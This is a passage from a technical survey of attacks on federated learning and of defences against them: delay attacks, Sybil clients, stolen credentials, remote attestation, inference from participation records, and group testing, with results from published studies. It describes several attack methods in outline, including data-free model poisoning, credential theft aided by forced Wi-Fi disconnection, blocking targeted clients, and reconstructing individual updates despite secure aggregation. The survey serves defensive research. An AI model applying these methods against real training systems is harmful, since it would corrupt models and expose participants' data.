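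$$z_c = \frac{0.6745\,(\lambda_c - \tilde{\lambda})}{\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the clients' times from $\tilde{\lambda}$. A score above a threshold, such as 2.5 or 5, counted as suspicious.

This test caught an attacker that ran its analysis in every round, but only when network delays were steady. When delays varied as much as they realistically do on long-distance connections, it also flagged honest clients. A second version, which compared each client with its own past times, raised no false alarms but missed the attacker, whose past times already included the extra work. Kuehne-Schlinkert found no configuration that both caught the attacker and avoided false alarms. The attacker could also pad its response time to match the median, or run the analysis separately from the training. Timing is therefore unlikely to expose an attack that adds only a single multiplication,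 which takes much less computation than the analysis.

### Delay attacks

In a delay attack, a client deliberately returns its update late. *RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in decentralised training, this spreads outdated models from peer to peer and the peers fall out of sync. The RepuNet system lowers the score of peers whose models arrive late. The FLARE reputation system also scores clients on timing.

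When training proceeds in rounds, an attacker can slow it by replying just before the server's deadline. Suppose that honest clients reply within 50 seconds and the server accepts updates for up to four minutes. If the server needs every update, one client that does this makes the round almost five times as long. Its update arrives on time and may have nothing wrong with it, so the server has no rule under which to reject it.

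An earlier deadline limits the damage, because a late update then counts as missing. *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (2024) tested a decentralised system in which clients ignored uploads that missed the deadline. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 0.85 percentage points when 20% of clients uploaded late, and by 1.3 points when 40% did.

Google invites more phones than it needs. Bonawitz and colleagues typically invited 130% of the target number, and 6% to 10% of phones dropped out. If the target is 100 updates, the server invites 130 phones and loses 8 to 13, which leaves 17 to 22 to spare. The server can therefore finish the round even if about that many phones are deliberately slow. A larger group of slow phones could delay the round until the deadline or cause the server to abandon it. Even a smaller group does some harm, because it leaves fewer spare phones and the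 server has to wait for slower honest ones.

The server cannot easily tell a delay attacker from an honest straggler. *FedLesScan* (2022), a study of slow clients, notes that malicious clients can pose as stragglers, although poisoning gives them more powerful options. The server can at least separate upload time from the wait before it. If a client sends nothing for three minutes and then uploads in five seconds, its upload link did not cause the delay, but a slow processor or a large dataset may have. *CLIP* (2025) modelled 20 clients, four of them slow, and found that rounds took 24.2% longer when the slow clients had processors a third slower, and 12.7% longer when they had 4G connections. In *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025), which trained models to detect cyberattacks, the slowest client in a round was typically the one with the largest dataset.

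The same pattern appeared on Meta's phones, and it means that excluding slow clients harms the model. Huba and colleagues compared rounds that waited for every client with rounds that invited 30% extra clients and discarded the slowest. Discarding the slowest cut training time from 131 hours to 19, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 68.4 to 73.0 across all clients and from 47.8 to 73.2 for clients with the most data.

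In a simulation, Hard and colleagues gave all examples of the digits 0 to 4 to 800 slow clients out of 3,400. When the server kept only the fastest replies, those clients' updates never entered the model. A defence that treats late clients as malicious would exclude the same updates.

Excluding slow clients can reduce accuracy only slightly when they resemble the rest. *DisAgg* (2026), which describes a form of secure aggregation, treated the slowest 10% of clients as dropouts and found that accuracy was about 1.5% lower after 30 rounds.

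### Stale updates

A late update is also stale, meaning that the client computed it from a model that the server has since replaced. If the client started from version $v$ and the server has reached version $v'$ when the update arrives, the staleness is $v' - v$. In synchronous training, the server works in rounds and normally discards an update that misses its round, so staleness cannot affect the model. A delay attack still slows training and keeps the late clients' contributions out of the model.

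Asynchronous training has no rounds for a client to miss. Papaya's server collects updates as they arrive and produces a new version of the model after a set number of them. In one of Meta's configurations, 1,300 phones trained at once and every 100 updates produced a new version. If each phone took a minute on average, the server would produce 13 versions a minute. An honest update would then be about 13 versions old on arrival, and one that an attacker held back for another four minutes would be about 65 versions old. Unlike in synchronous training, the delay wouldn't hold up other clients, but the attacker's update would be based on a much older version of the model.

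Papaya gives staler updates less weight, which limits the harm they do. At Meta, where delays were moderate, asynchronous training reached the same accuracy as synchronous training up to five times as fast. Hard and colleagues simulated much longer delays and found the asynchronous method unstable when some clients were extremely late.

*FLINT* (2026) compares how synchronous and asynchronous training respond to the same attack, in which an attacker jams a client's radio link. In synchronous training, one jammed client stalled the whole round, and the harm ended when the jamming stopped. In asynchronous training, the model's error rose instead, and a short period of jamming had a delayed effect that continued after it ended. The attacker was outside the federation, but a client that withheld its own updates would delay them similarly. An operator investigating a delay attack should therefore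 check round durations in a synchronous system, and staleness and model error in an asynchronous one.

### Missed rounds

A server can also count how often a client fails to deliver. The useful figure is the number of failures divided by the number of invitations:

$$\text{miss rate}_k = \frac{\text{invitations that client } k \text{ accepted but did not complete}}{\text{invitations that client } k \text{ accepted}}$$

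Dividing the number of rounds a phone completed by the total number of rounds would be badly misleading, because a server like Google's rejects most phones each round. A phone that contributed to 2 rounds out of 100 may have completed every round it was selected for, and missed the other 98 because it was unavailable or the server didn't select it.

The server also has to distinguish phones that stopped from phones that reported too late. Bonawitz and colleagues counted almost 1.5 million training sessions in one population of phones. The phone uploaded its update successfully in 75% of them. In 22%, the phone finished training but the server had closed the reporting window. Only 2% broke off partway, for instance because someone picked up the phone. If an operator counted rejected uploads as failures, an average honest phone would appear to fail about a quarter of the time, mostly because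 the server had invited more phones than it needed.

A miss rate based on few invitations is unreliable. Suppose that honest phones drop out 8% of the time, independently in each round. About 15% of honest phones with two invitations would miss at least one, giving them a miss rate of at least 50%. Only about 1.8% would miss at least 5 of 20, but in a population of ten million that is still 180,000 phones. Real dropouts are not independent. Bonawitz and colleagues saw more of them during the day, when people use their phones, so someone who charges a phone at work will have a worse record than someone who charges it overnight. An attacker on the network can also cause a missed round by blocking the client's update.

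The number of missed rounds is more informative in a cross-silo federation, because the server invites every organisation to every round and the operator can see which ones failed to reply. A hospital that misses six rounds in a row has a fault, a policy change or a reason to stay away, and the operator can call to ask which.

Deliberately skipping rounds does limited damage unless the client has data that nobody else has. *Keep It Simple* (2023) made clients drop out at random and found that cutting a client's participation by 75% reduced accuracy by less than 15%. Reducing one client's participation from 50% to 25% lowered accuracy by almost 10%, while dropouts by either of two others lowered it by less than 5%. But a client that wants to poison the model can influence a round only if the server accepts its update, so it has good reason to reply on time and miss as few invitations as possible.

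## Can traffic expose fake clients and intruders?

A server can learn from a client's response times and missed rounds only if it knows which client it is dealing with. An attacker can undermine this in three ways. It can enrol and control many fake clients, called Sybil clients. It can steal an honest client's credentials and connect as that client. It can also break into a participating client or the server.

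Authentication works well against Sybil clients if someone checks each applicant before issuing a credential. It works less well against credential theft, because a copied key is as valid as the original. It does almost nothing against an intruder on a participating machine, because that machine still presents its own valid credential.

### Sybil clients

Fake clients are easy to create because an attacker can run many emulated Android phones on one computer, as Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) note in *Fake or Compromised?*. They argue that large deployments such as Gboard and Siri have protections against this, but applications built on third-party software may not. Studies of fake clients usually let the attacker control more than 10% of the federation, compared with less than 1% in studies of compromised devices.

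Fake clients need no data. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, introduced the first model-poisoning attack designed for them. The attacker picks a model $w'$ that performs badly, for instance one with random parameters, and each fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number. This pulls the global model towards the bad one, and it lowered accuracy significantly even when the server capped the size of updates. Like a free-rider, a fake client can hide how little work this takes by waiting before it replies.

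Extra identities also make an attacker more likely to be selected. If a server picks 100 of 10,000 clients at random each round, an attacker with one identity has a 1% chance of being selected in a given round, while an attacker with 100 identities has a 63% chance of having at least one selected. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) adds that spreading an attack over many identities avoids alarms triggered by a single identity's misbehaviour.

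The direct remedy for fake clients, or Sybils, is to control enrolment. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) simulated ten hospitals training a model to predict deaths in hospital, and added 2 to 15 Sybils. In the hardest attack, the Sybils trained on real patient records with flipped labels. Three robust aggregation rules worked while Sybils were a minority, but all failed once Sybils made up half of the participants. Accepting updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority kept out every Sybil, even when Sybils were 60% of those trying to take part. This check added about 1% to training time on a local test ledger. However, an attacker who can deceive or corrupt the authority can still obtain fake identities.

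Monitoring matters more where anyone can enrol. Several hundred new clients within an hour may come from one attacker's script, or from an app release or a hospital group joining. Identities that connect, reply and disconnect at the same times may be running on one computer, or they may be following a schedule set by the software or the server. An operator should therefore look for matching timing that the schedule does not explain, such as 50 clients that all pause for the same 40 seconds. An attacker can hide even this by adding random delays.

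Fake clients, or Sybils, can also send similar updates. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, introduces FoolsGold, a defence that compares clients' accumulated updates and gives less weight to clients that are too similar. In one simulation, ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and every Sybil held the same images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. FoolsGold withstood attacks with enough Sybils to defeat other rules. But it failed when Tertulino and colleagues added independent noise to each Sybil's update.

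Fung and colleagues also describe an attack that adds traffic without making any single client's traffic look unusual. Five Sybils joined ten honest clients and kept the model from meeting the usual test for stopping, so every client kept training and uploading for as long as the attacker wanted. An operator would notice the number of rounds before noticing any particular client. Sybils can also leave and return under new names, so the server has no history to compare.

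### Radio signals as evidence of one attacker

A nearby receiver can measure features of clients' radio signals that a distant server cannot. *Channel based detection of Sybil attacks in wireless networks* (2009) relies on how walls and furniture distort a radio signal differently depending on where it starts. If two supposed clients' signals show the same distortion, they probably come from the same place. *Mobility Discloses Genuinity* (Rahman, Illi and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of measurement with signal strength and Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by movement.

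These methods have known weaknesses. An attacker with several radios can defeat detection based on signal strength, according to the survey *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020). Another approach compares vehicles' routes, assuming that one car's fake identities travel together. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026) report 99% detection in sparse areas but warn that honest vehicles on overlapping routes have caused many false alarms in earlier systems.

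These four works concern wireless or vehicle networks in general, and none tested its method on federated learning clients. *FedSwitch* (2026) instead uses federated learning to train a model that infers where a radio transmission came from. Radio checks might suit a drone swarm or vehicles near a roadside unit, but they cannot help a server that receives updates over the internet, because the radio measurements never reach it.

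### Stolen credentials

In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) tested the use of stolen credentials on physical testbeds, with Raspberry Pi and NVIDIA Jetson computers standing in for drones. The clients ran Flower, encrypted their connections with TLS and proved their identity by signing a timestamp with a private key. The attacker was assumed to already have a copy of one client's key. It forced the real client offline with forged Wi-Fi messages, then connected with the copied key, and the server accepted it as the returning client.

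The forged messages worked because the Wi-Fi network did not use an available protection against them. When the attacker used them to disconnect 20% to 80% of the Raspberry Pi clients over four rounds, the disconnections alone reduced final accuracy from 57.0% to 49.8% with evenly distributed data and from 55.4% to 39.6% with uneven data.

In the server's log, this attack looks like a drone that lost its signal and reconnected. A wireless monitor near the drones could detect the burst of disconnection messages, but the server could not. Without the forced disconnection, the attack would be easier to spot because the attacker and the victim would both be using the credential at the same time.

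Two simultaneous connections under one client's identity can have innocent explanations. When a phone moves from Wi-Fi to mobile data, it may open a new connection before the server notices that the old one is dead. A hospital may keep a standby machine with the same certificate. The evidence is much stronger if both connections stay active and deliver different updates for the same round. *FL-APU* (2025), a design for federations of companies, suggests asking for more identifying information if the same token arrives from two devices. It also issues new tokens after each training process, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. But a thief who steals a company's login to the management website can take over its identity.

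If the thief and the victim are never online at the same time, the server can look for a change in the client's address or TLS fingerprint. The fingerprint comes from the first message of a TLS connection, in which the client lists the encryption methods and options it supports. Programs differ in what they list and in what order, so the list often identifies the software. If a hospital's client has always used one Python library and suddenly connects with another, it may be an impostor, or someone may have upgraded the software. A thief who installs the same version of Flower as the victim will probably have the same fingerprint.

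Address and fingerprint checks come from general intrusion detection. Nobody appears to have measured how well they detect stolen credentials in federated learning.

### Intruders on a client or the server

An intruder on a hospital's training machine has the right address, certificate and software. *Privacy and Trust Redefined in Federated Machine Learning* (2021), which describes a hospital federation built with verifiable credentials, acknowledges that a compromised hospital would still hold a valid credential. So a monitor has to look at what the machine does, including any unexplained outbound traffic.

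An intruder who wants the model may request it outside the scheduled rounds. If a consortium trains every Tuesday night and one member downloads the model on Friday, the download is worth investigating. Off-schedule requests can also come from a delayed retry or a clock set to the wrong time zone. On a system like Google's, phones make contact whenever they are idle and charging, so there is no fixed schedule to compare requests against.

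Repeatedly downloading the model without returning an update is another possible sign of theft or free-riding. But honest phones also fail to deliver updates, usually because their uploads arrive too late. Bonawitz and colleagues describe evaluation tasks, in which phones download a model, test it on their own data and report only metrics. The operator should therefore exclude evaluation tasks and count only clients that never try to upload. A client that crashes every time it loads the model will still look suspicious, and an intruder can avoid the check by returning a fake update.

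A compromised server is harder to detect because the intruder may control the logs. The server can still prove its identity to clients, since the intruder has its key. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that a malicious server could invent clients or preferentially select compromised ones. This threatens privacy even under secure aggregation, because an attacker who controls 99 of the 100 updates in a sum can subtract them and recover the honest client's update.

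Meta's Papaya lets clients check the program that runs in the server's secure enclave. Huba and colleagues describe publishing the program's code and a hash of it. A client sends its private inputs only after verifying that the enclave is genuine and runs that program. This check detects a modified program, but it does not stop the server from adding fake clients while running the published one.

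### A hospital and a phone

Suppose five hospitals in one group reach the internet through a gateway with a single public address. A rule of one client per address would exclude four of them. The server can instead tell them apart by their certificates, which an ordinary gateway leaves unchanged. If someone copies one hospital's key to a laptop in another, the public address stays the same and won't reveal the theft, but the gateway's log could show which internal machine connected. A gateway's address rarely changes, so use of the key from outside the group would be noticeable, and the operator could call the hospital to ask about it.

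A phone may connect from home one night and from an office the next day, so a new address means very little. Mobile networks and large offices put many phones behind one address, so 500 clients at one address could be an office building or one computer running emulators. A change of address during a round is more informative in Google's system, where the software stops training if the phone leaves an unmetered network. But phones take part in that system anonymously, so the server has no user identity to link a phone's visits. These signals are therefore useful for deciding which hospital to call, but they are a poor basis for automatically excluding phones.

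### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation provides stronger evidence because it checks the device and its software directly. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes what an attestation report contains. A server could use one to check a client as follows:

1. The server sends the client a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Protected hardware on the client computes a hash of the program that is running.
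3. The hardware signs the hash and the nonce with a key that its manufacturer has endorsed.
4. The server checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hash with that of the approved program.

A modified program has a different hash. An emulator cannot produce the signature without a key from genuine hardware, and an attacker cannot reuse an old report because its nonce would be wrong. If the client's credential also stays inside the hardware, a thief cannot simply copy it.

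On phones, the operating system's maker may do much of the checking. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes SafetyNet, an older Google service. The app's server sent a nonce to the phone, Google's software on the phone examined the device, and Google's servers returned a signed result. The app then passed the result to its server, which verified it.

A hash taken before training does not show what happened during training. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that tries to verify the training itself. A recorder in protected hardware logs the order in which parts of the training program run and any changes to important variables, such as the gradients. The hardware then signs a hash of this log, the update and the nonce. The server rejects the update if,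 for example, the weights changed without going through the normal training step.

In simulations with 100 clients, backdoors worked on 8% to 71% of test inputs under plain averaging and on none under Sentinel. The attacks either diverted the program to a malicious training routine or replaced the update, which are the changes Sentinel records. On Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training 9% to 20% slower, and the server needed less than 7 milliseconds to verify a report. *ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) attests each step from preparing the data to training the model, with less than 12% overhead.

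### Combining attestation with adaptive aggregation

*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., PeerJ Computer Science, 2025) describes SHeRAA-FL, a system that combines attestation with checks on data and updates. It trains models to recognise types of network traffic, such as email or Netflix. The clients are devices such as routers, grouped by organisation.

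Before training, each client sends hashes of its programs and dataset, a count of its running processes and open ports, and a small test model trained on its data. The server removes clients whose identifier, IP address, certificate or attestation program does not match its list. It then gives each remaining client a trust score:

- 15 points for an unaltered training program
- 5 points for having the fewest running processes or open ports
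- 5 points if the attestation program finds no repeated backdoor pattern in the data
- 10 points for the best test model in the group, or 5 points for another that scores above 60%

The client with the highest score combines the updates for its organisation. A client with an altered training program must hand over its dataset or be excluded. A trusted client then trains on that dataset using the approved program. Clients with below-median trust scores normally share 20% of the weight in the average. In the second round, the system tries several aggregation rules and keeps the one that produces the most accurate model.

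The study tested label flipping, model poisoning, backdoors and synthetic data from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic fakes. The table shows results when four of the six clients were malicious. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses examples of a class or wrongly assigns others to it.

| Attack | Measure | SHeRAA-FL | Plain averaging | Krum |
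|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels flipped | Accuracy | 86.4% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| One class's labels flipped | F1 for that class | 0.96 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Weights set to zero | Accuracy | 90.3% | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| Gradient reversed | Accuracy | 91.2% | 31.0% | 90.7% |
| Backdoor | Successes in five attempts | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| GAN-generated data | F1 for the targeted class | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

With no attackers, SHeRAA-FL reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for plain averaging. It took about 25% longer to train than the other methods and used 19% more memory.

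The comparison puts Krum at a disadvantage, because Krum assumes that attackers are a minority. With three attackers flipping all labels, SHeRAA-FL scored 89.4% and Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several updates, scored 89.1%. With two attackers reversing gradients, Krum scored 88.8% and SHeRAA-FL 84.9%. In another baseline, the server already knew who the attackers were and reduced their weight. This baseline scored 82.4% when four clients flipped all labels, which suggests that much of SHeRAA-FL's advantage comes from identifying which clients to distrust.

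Attestation explains only part of that identification. Attackers had to change the training program to set weights to zero or reverse gradients, which changes the program's hash. The backdoor attack copied one pattern into 20,000 examples per attacker, and the attestation program checks for repeated patterns. Flipping labels leaves the training program unchanged, so the system has to detect it from the poor performance of the client's test model on the server's own data. The experiments do not measure how much each check contributed.

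They are also weak evidence about real hardware or networks. The server and all six clients ran on one computer for three rounds, with a software simulator in place of the security chip. The fixed list of IP addresses is reasonable for an organisation's routers, but it would remove any phone that moved to another Wi-Fi network.

### Approved software can train on false data

Attestation can show that a client ran the approved program on a particular dataset, but not that the dataset's labels are true. If a bank relabels fraudulent transactions before loading the data, the program, hash and signature are all still correct. Sentinel prevents changes to the dataset after loading, so it would not stop this. Attestation is more useful if an auditor has already examined the data, because a matching hash then shows that the client used the examined version.

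A genuine device does not necessarily have an independent owner. One person can buy 100 phones and feed them all the same misleading text, which is the content-farm problem that Google left open. Attestation makes such Sybils more expensive because each one needs a real phone. It also produces false alarms, since an honest hospital that installs a security update may fail the check until the server's operator approves the new version.

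Tertulino and colleagues ran into the same limit with their credential gate, which admitted hospitals that flipped their own labels because those hospitals were genuine members. When they added a median after the gate, taking the middle value of each parameter across the admitted updates, the system withstood both these hospitals and the Sybils. The gate kept the Sybils from becoming a majority, and the median limited the influence of the few dishonest members who remained.

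## What can participation records show when individual updates are hidden?

The median that Tertulino and colleagues use after their credential gate compares individual updates, so it does not work under ordinary secure aggregation. The server still has a record of which clients took part in each round, and can test the shared model on its own data before and after. If the model tends to do badly in rounds that include a particular client, that client may be the cause.

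### Six clients, three per round

Suppose a server selects three of six clients in each round and measures how far the model's loss falls. Each honest client lowers the loss by 1 point when it takes part, while client F, which is harmful, raises it by 2 points. If these effects add up, a group of three honest clients lowers the loss by 3 points, and any group that includes F leaves it unchanged.

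| Round | Clients | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | 3 |
| 2 | B, C, E | 3 |
| 3 | C, D, F | 0 |
| 4 | A, D, E | 3 |
| 5 | B, E, F | 0 |
| 6 | A, C, F | 0 |

The simplest estimate for a client is the average improvement over the rounds it joined. F averages 0, and A, B, D and E average 2. C is honest but averages only 1 because it shared two of its three rounds with F. Comparing rounds 2 and 5 clears C. B and E took part in both, so the 3-point difference must come from having F in place of C.

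The server can make all such comparisons at once by treating the rounds as equations. Let $a_{t,i}$ be 1 if client $i$ took part in round $t$ and 0 if it did not, let $u_i$ be the client's effect, and let $v_t$ be the improvement in that round:

$$\sum_i a_{t,i}\,u_i = v_t$$

The only solution to the six equations is 1 for each honest client and −2 for F. With more rounds than clients, the server can use least squares to find the effects that best fit all the rounds. The usual solution is $u = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$, where $A$ is the table of ones and zeros.

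Real training is noisier. Suppose chance reduces the improvement in round 2 from 3 points to 1 and raises that in round 5 from 0 to 2. C's average is now 0.33 and F's is 0.67, so C wrongly appears to be the malicious client. Comparing rounds 2 and 5 leads to the same mistake. If each round's result has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that C looks worse than F after these six rounds is about one in seven. After all 20 possible groups of three have each trained for one round, the probability falls to about one in 200.

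More rounds do not help the server tell apart clients that always participate together. If E and F are two phones that charge in the same bedroom, every round might include both or neither. The server can work out that their combined effect is −1, but it cannot tell from the records whether E did all the damage, F did, or each did some.

When every client joins every round, their participation records are identical and the method cannot tell them apart. This rules it out for many federations of hospitals or banks, where response times and missed rounds were most informative. The method also does poorly with very large populations like Google's, where a given phone appears rarely and supplies well under 1% of the sum. Participation records are most useful when there are perhaps a few dozen clients and the server selects only some of them each round.

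The timing of a client's participation can also mislead the server. A model usually improves quickly at first and slowly later, so a client that happened to join early rounds looks better than one that joined late. The server's test data can mislead it too. A children's hospital may appear harmful if the server tests only on adult patients.

### Using participation records to choose whom to block

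Severi and colleagues turned this correlation into an attack. The attacker watches encrypted traffic to see which clients take part in each round. It also joins the federation as an ordinary client, which gives it the shared model after every round. It wants the model to fail on one class of examples, and it holds a sample $D^*$ of that class. After round $t$ it computes

$$L_t = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t, D^*)$$

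where $f_t$ is the shared model after the round and $\ell$ is its loss on the sample. $L_t$ is positive if the round made the model better at the chosen class. The attacker credits this value to every client that took part, averages each client's credits over the rounds it joined, and blocks the updates of the clients with the highest averages.

In the simulations, the server selected ten clients per round, and 15 clients held most of the examples of the class the attacker was targeting. After 70 rounds, the attacker's list of 15 suspects included an average of 11.75 of them on DBPedia, a set of short articles sorted by topic, and 7 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Picking 15 clients at random would have found an average of 3.75 on DBPedia, which had 60 clients, and 2.25 on EMNIST, which had 100. An attacker who could read the updates found all 15 on DBPedia and 14 on EMNIST. Severi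 and colleagues suggest that classes in DBPedia, the more complex dataset, are more distinct, so the model forgets the targeted class when a round includes none of the 15 clients, and its loss on that class jumps. These rounds are informative but rare, making up only about one in 20 on DBPedia.

The attacker started blocking clients after 30 rounds. By round 200, blocking five clients had cut accuracy on the chosen DBPedia class from 53% to 6%, while blocking five at random left it at 54%. The same attack cut accuracy on the chosen class from 55% to 38% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 80% to 78% on EMNIST after 100 rounds. Accuracy across all classes fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator who watched only the overall figure could easily miss the attack. In one setting, an attacker that could watch only 20 of the 60 FashionMNIST clients still reduced accuracy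 on the chosen class by about 44% of its original value.

The server can use the same calculation as a defence. It computes the scores with its own examples of the class and selects the most useful clients more often. If it identifies 15 of 60 clients and doubles their chance of selection, they fill about half the places in a round instead of a quarter. Choosing these clients more often helps because the attacker blocks only some of the clients that hold the class. In a longer test on another DBPedia class, with a server that saw only combined updates, the attack reduced accuracy from 87% to 32% and the defence raised it to 96%.

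The defence failed when some clients also poisoned their updates. Accuracy on that class fell to 0%, and selecting useful clients more often raised it only to 3%. Adding a cap on the size of each update raised it to 93%. Under secure aggregation, however, the server cannot see individual updates, so the cryptographic protocol would have to enforce the cap. Rewarding clients for past usefulness is also risky, because an attacker could train honestly until the server selects it more often and then send poisoned updates.

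In Severi and colleagues' attack, the blocked clients train as instructed and send their updates, but in the server's log they look like clients that keep dropping out. Expelling them would complete the attack, so before penalising a client for missed rounds, the operator should check whether the model used to improve on some class when that client took part. If several useful clients disappear at about the same time, especially if they share a network, someone may be interfering with their traffic.

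### Inferring the quality of hidden updates

Two years before that attack, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, used participation records to rank clients by the quality of their data. They wrote down the linear equations but did not rely on them, because the improvement to expect from a round changes as training goes on. They used three simple rules instead:

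- Every client in a round gains a point if the round improved the model more than the previous round did.
- Every client in a round loses a point if the round improved the model less than the next round did.
- Every client in a round loses a point if the round made the model worse.

The first two rules rely on improvements normally shrinking over time, so it is unusual for a round to improve the model more than the previous round did. In the six-client example, only round 4 does this. A, D and E gain a point for round 4, and C, D and F lose one for round 3. C and F therefore tie for last place, and the server needs more rounds to separate them.

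Pejó and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with 5, 25 and 100 clients. In some runs one client reversed its update, and in others one client was a free-rider that sent zeros. The table gives average scores for the larger of their two networks on CIFAR-10 images.

| Clients (selected per round) | Attacker | Honest clients in the same runs | Free-rider | Honest clients in the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
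| 5 (2) | −27.8 | −4.8 | −25.0 | −4.5 |
| 25 (5) | −26.3 | −7.1 | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| 100 (10) | −14.9 | −10.2 | −9.4 | −10.2 |

With five clients, the scores clearly separate both the attacker and the free-rider from honest clients. With 100 clients, the attacker still scores below the honest average, but the free-rider scores slightly above it. Each of the 100 clients joined only about 10 of the 100 rounds and supplied a tenth of the sum in each, whereas each of the five clients joined about 40 rounds and supplied half of the sum. A free-rider is also harder to find than an attacker because it merely fails to help.

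These averages do not show how much individual honest clients vary, and Pejó and colleagues do not give a false positive rate. The method ranks clients, so one comes last even if all are honest. An operator would need to set a threshold using runs without attackers before excluding anyone. *Detect & Score* (2025), which Pejó co-wrote, concludes that quality inference does not detect misbehaviour accurately enough because it depends on the random selection of clients.

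Pejó and colleagues regard the method as both a tool and a privacy leak, since it reveals which clients have poor data. They suggest having every client join every round, or hiding from the server which clients took part. Either change would also remove the evidence the server uses to find attackers.

If $v_t$ is the whole combined update instead of a single measure of improvement, solving the same equations gives an estimate of each client's update, which can expose much more than data quality. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious server could do this by sending out the same model every round, so that each client's update stays roughly constant. With an exact log of who took part, the calculation is a simple regression. Without one, the server could still reconstruct participation from periodic counts of how often each device had trained, the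 kind of record Google's system collected. The attack worked on simulated federations of up to thousands of clients. An operator who keeps detailed participation logs to catch attackers is therefore storing information that could help undo secure aggregation.

### Testing overlapping groups

A server can choose useful combinations of clients instead of waiting for random selection to produce them. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) does this by adapting group testing, in which laboratories can find infected people by testing pooled samples from overlapping groups. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups, uses secure aggregation to obtain one combined model for each group, and tests each combined model.

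The six groups in the first table would work for this. Groups 1, 2 and 4 test clean, which clears A, B, C, D and E and leaves only F. The group results all come from the same round, whereas participation records span many rounds, so the natural slowdown in learning does not affect the comparison. The server can also make sure no two clients are in exactly the same groups. Group testing therefore works even if every client joins every round.

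In the main experiments, the server assigned 15 clients to eight overlapping groups of four. It measured each group's combined model on 100 test examples, sorted the groups into clusters with similar results, and treated the groups in the best cluster as clean. Because a test can be wrong, the server then calculated how well the full pattern of results fitted each client being malicious or honest, instead of clearing everyone in a clean group.

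On CIFAR-10, five of the 15 clients relabelled pictures of horses as deer. With no defence, the final model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer. The more aggressive version of FedGT reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% possible if the server had known the attackers in advance. The server ran the test only once, in the fifth of 30 rounds. However, this version also removed some honest clients, and overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% with no defence. A more cautious version, which removed only as many clients as it estimated to be malicious, had an accuracy of 79.5% but still mistook 18.6% of horses for deer.

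Honest clients fared worse when their data differed. Xhemrishi and colleagues also used ISIC2019, a set of skin images that they divided partly by the imaging system that produced them. With no attackers, the aggressive version of the defence lowered accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 63.3% to 60.7%. When five clients labelled melanomas as moles, it reduced the attack's success from 38.7% to 17.7% but also lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%. Some honest clients made the combined model worse because their data was unusual, and a test of the combined model cannot distinguish them from attackers.

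Group testing also reduces privacy. With these groups, each update was hidden in a sum over four clients instead of 15, and the test round needed about twice as much communication. A malicious client could recognise the test round from the extra messages, send an honest update, and return to poisoning in the next round, unless the server repeats the test.

In *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), clients combine their updates in groups of three, and the server sees only each group's total. If a total harms the model by more than a set amount, all three members receive a bad mark. The system then forms new groups and repeats the test, expelling any client whose bad marks pass a limit. If 20% of clients in a large federation are malicious, an honest client shares a group with at least one of them about 36% of the time, whereas a malicious client's group always contains one. Over many rounds,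 malicious clients therefore collect more bad marks than honest ones.

Zhao and colleagues report that their system found more than 95% of malicious clients and flagged at most 5% of honest ones in tests on four datasets. They assume that a malicious client sends a bad update in every round. A client that poisoned only occasionally would collect bad marks more slowly and could stay below the limit. The system also hides each update among only three clients, fewer than in FedGT.

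### When the evidence comes from the clients

A server could avoid all this inference by asking each client how its training went. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have every client report its average training loss along with its update. If a client reports a loss of $r_t$ in round $t$, the server computes the relative change since the previous round:

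$$c_t = \frac{|r_t - r_{t-1}|}{r_{t-1}}$$

The server adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It flags a client if $c_t$ is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, because a free-rider's loss may barely move. The server reduces the weight of a flagged client's update for a fixed number of rounds, and each new alarm restarts the count. This stops an attacker from regaining full influence by behaving well for a single round, but still lets an honest client eventually recover its weight.

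In a simulation with five clients, one of them malicious, this method reached 84% accuracy on handwritten digits after 20 rounds, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The comparison is hard to interpret because Bhaskar and colleagues describe the attack as altering the reported loss, which plain averaging does not use. A false loss report alone could not have reduced plain averaging's accuracy to 41%, so either the malicious client also sent harmful updates or the two runs differed in some other way.

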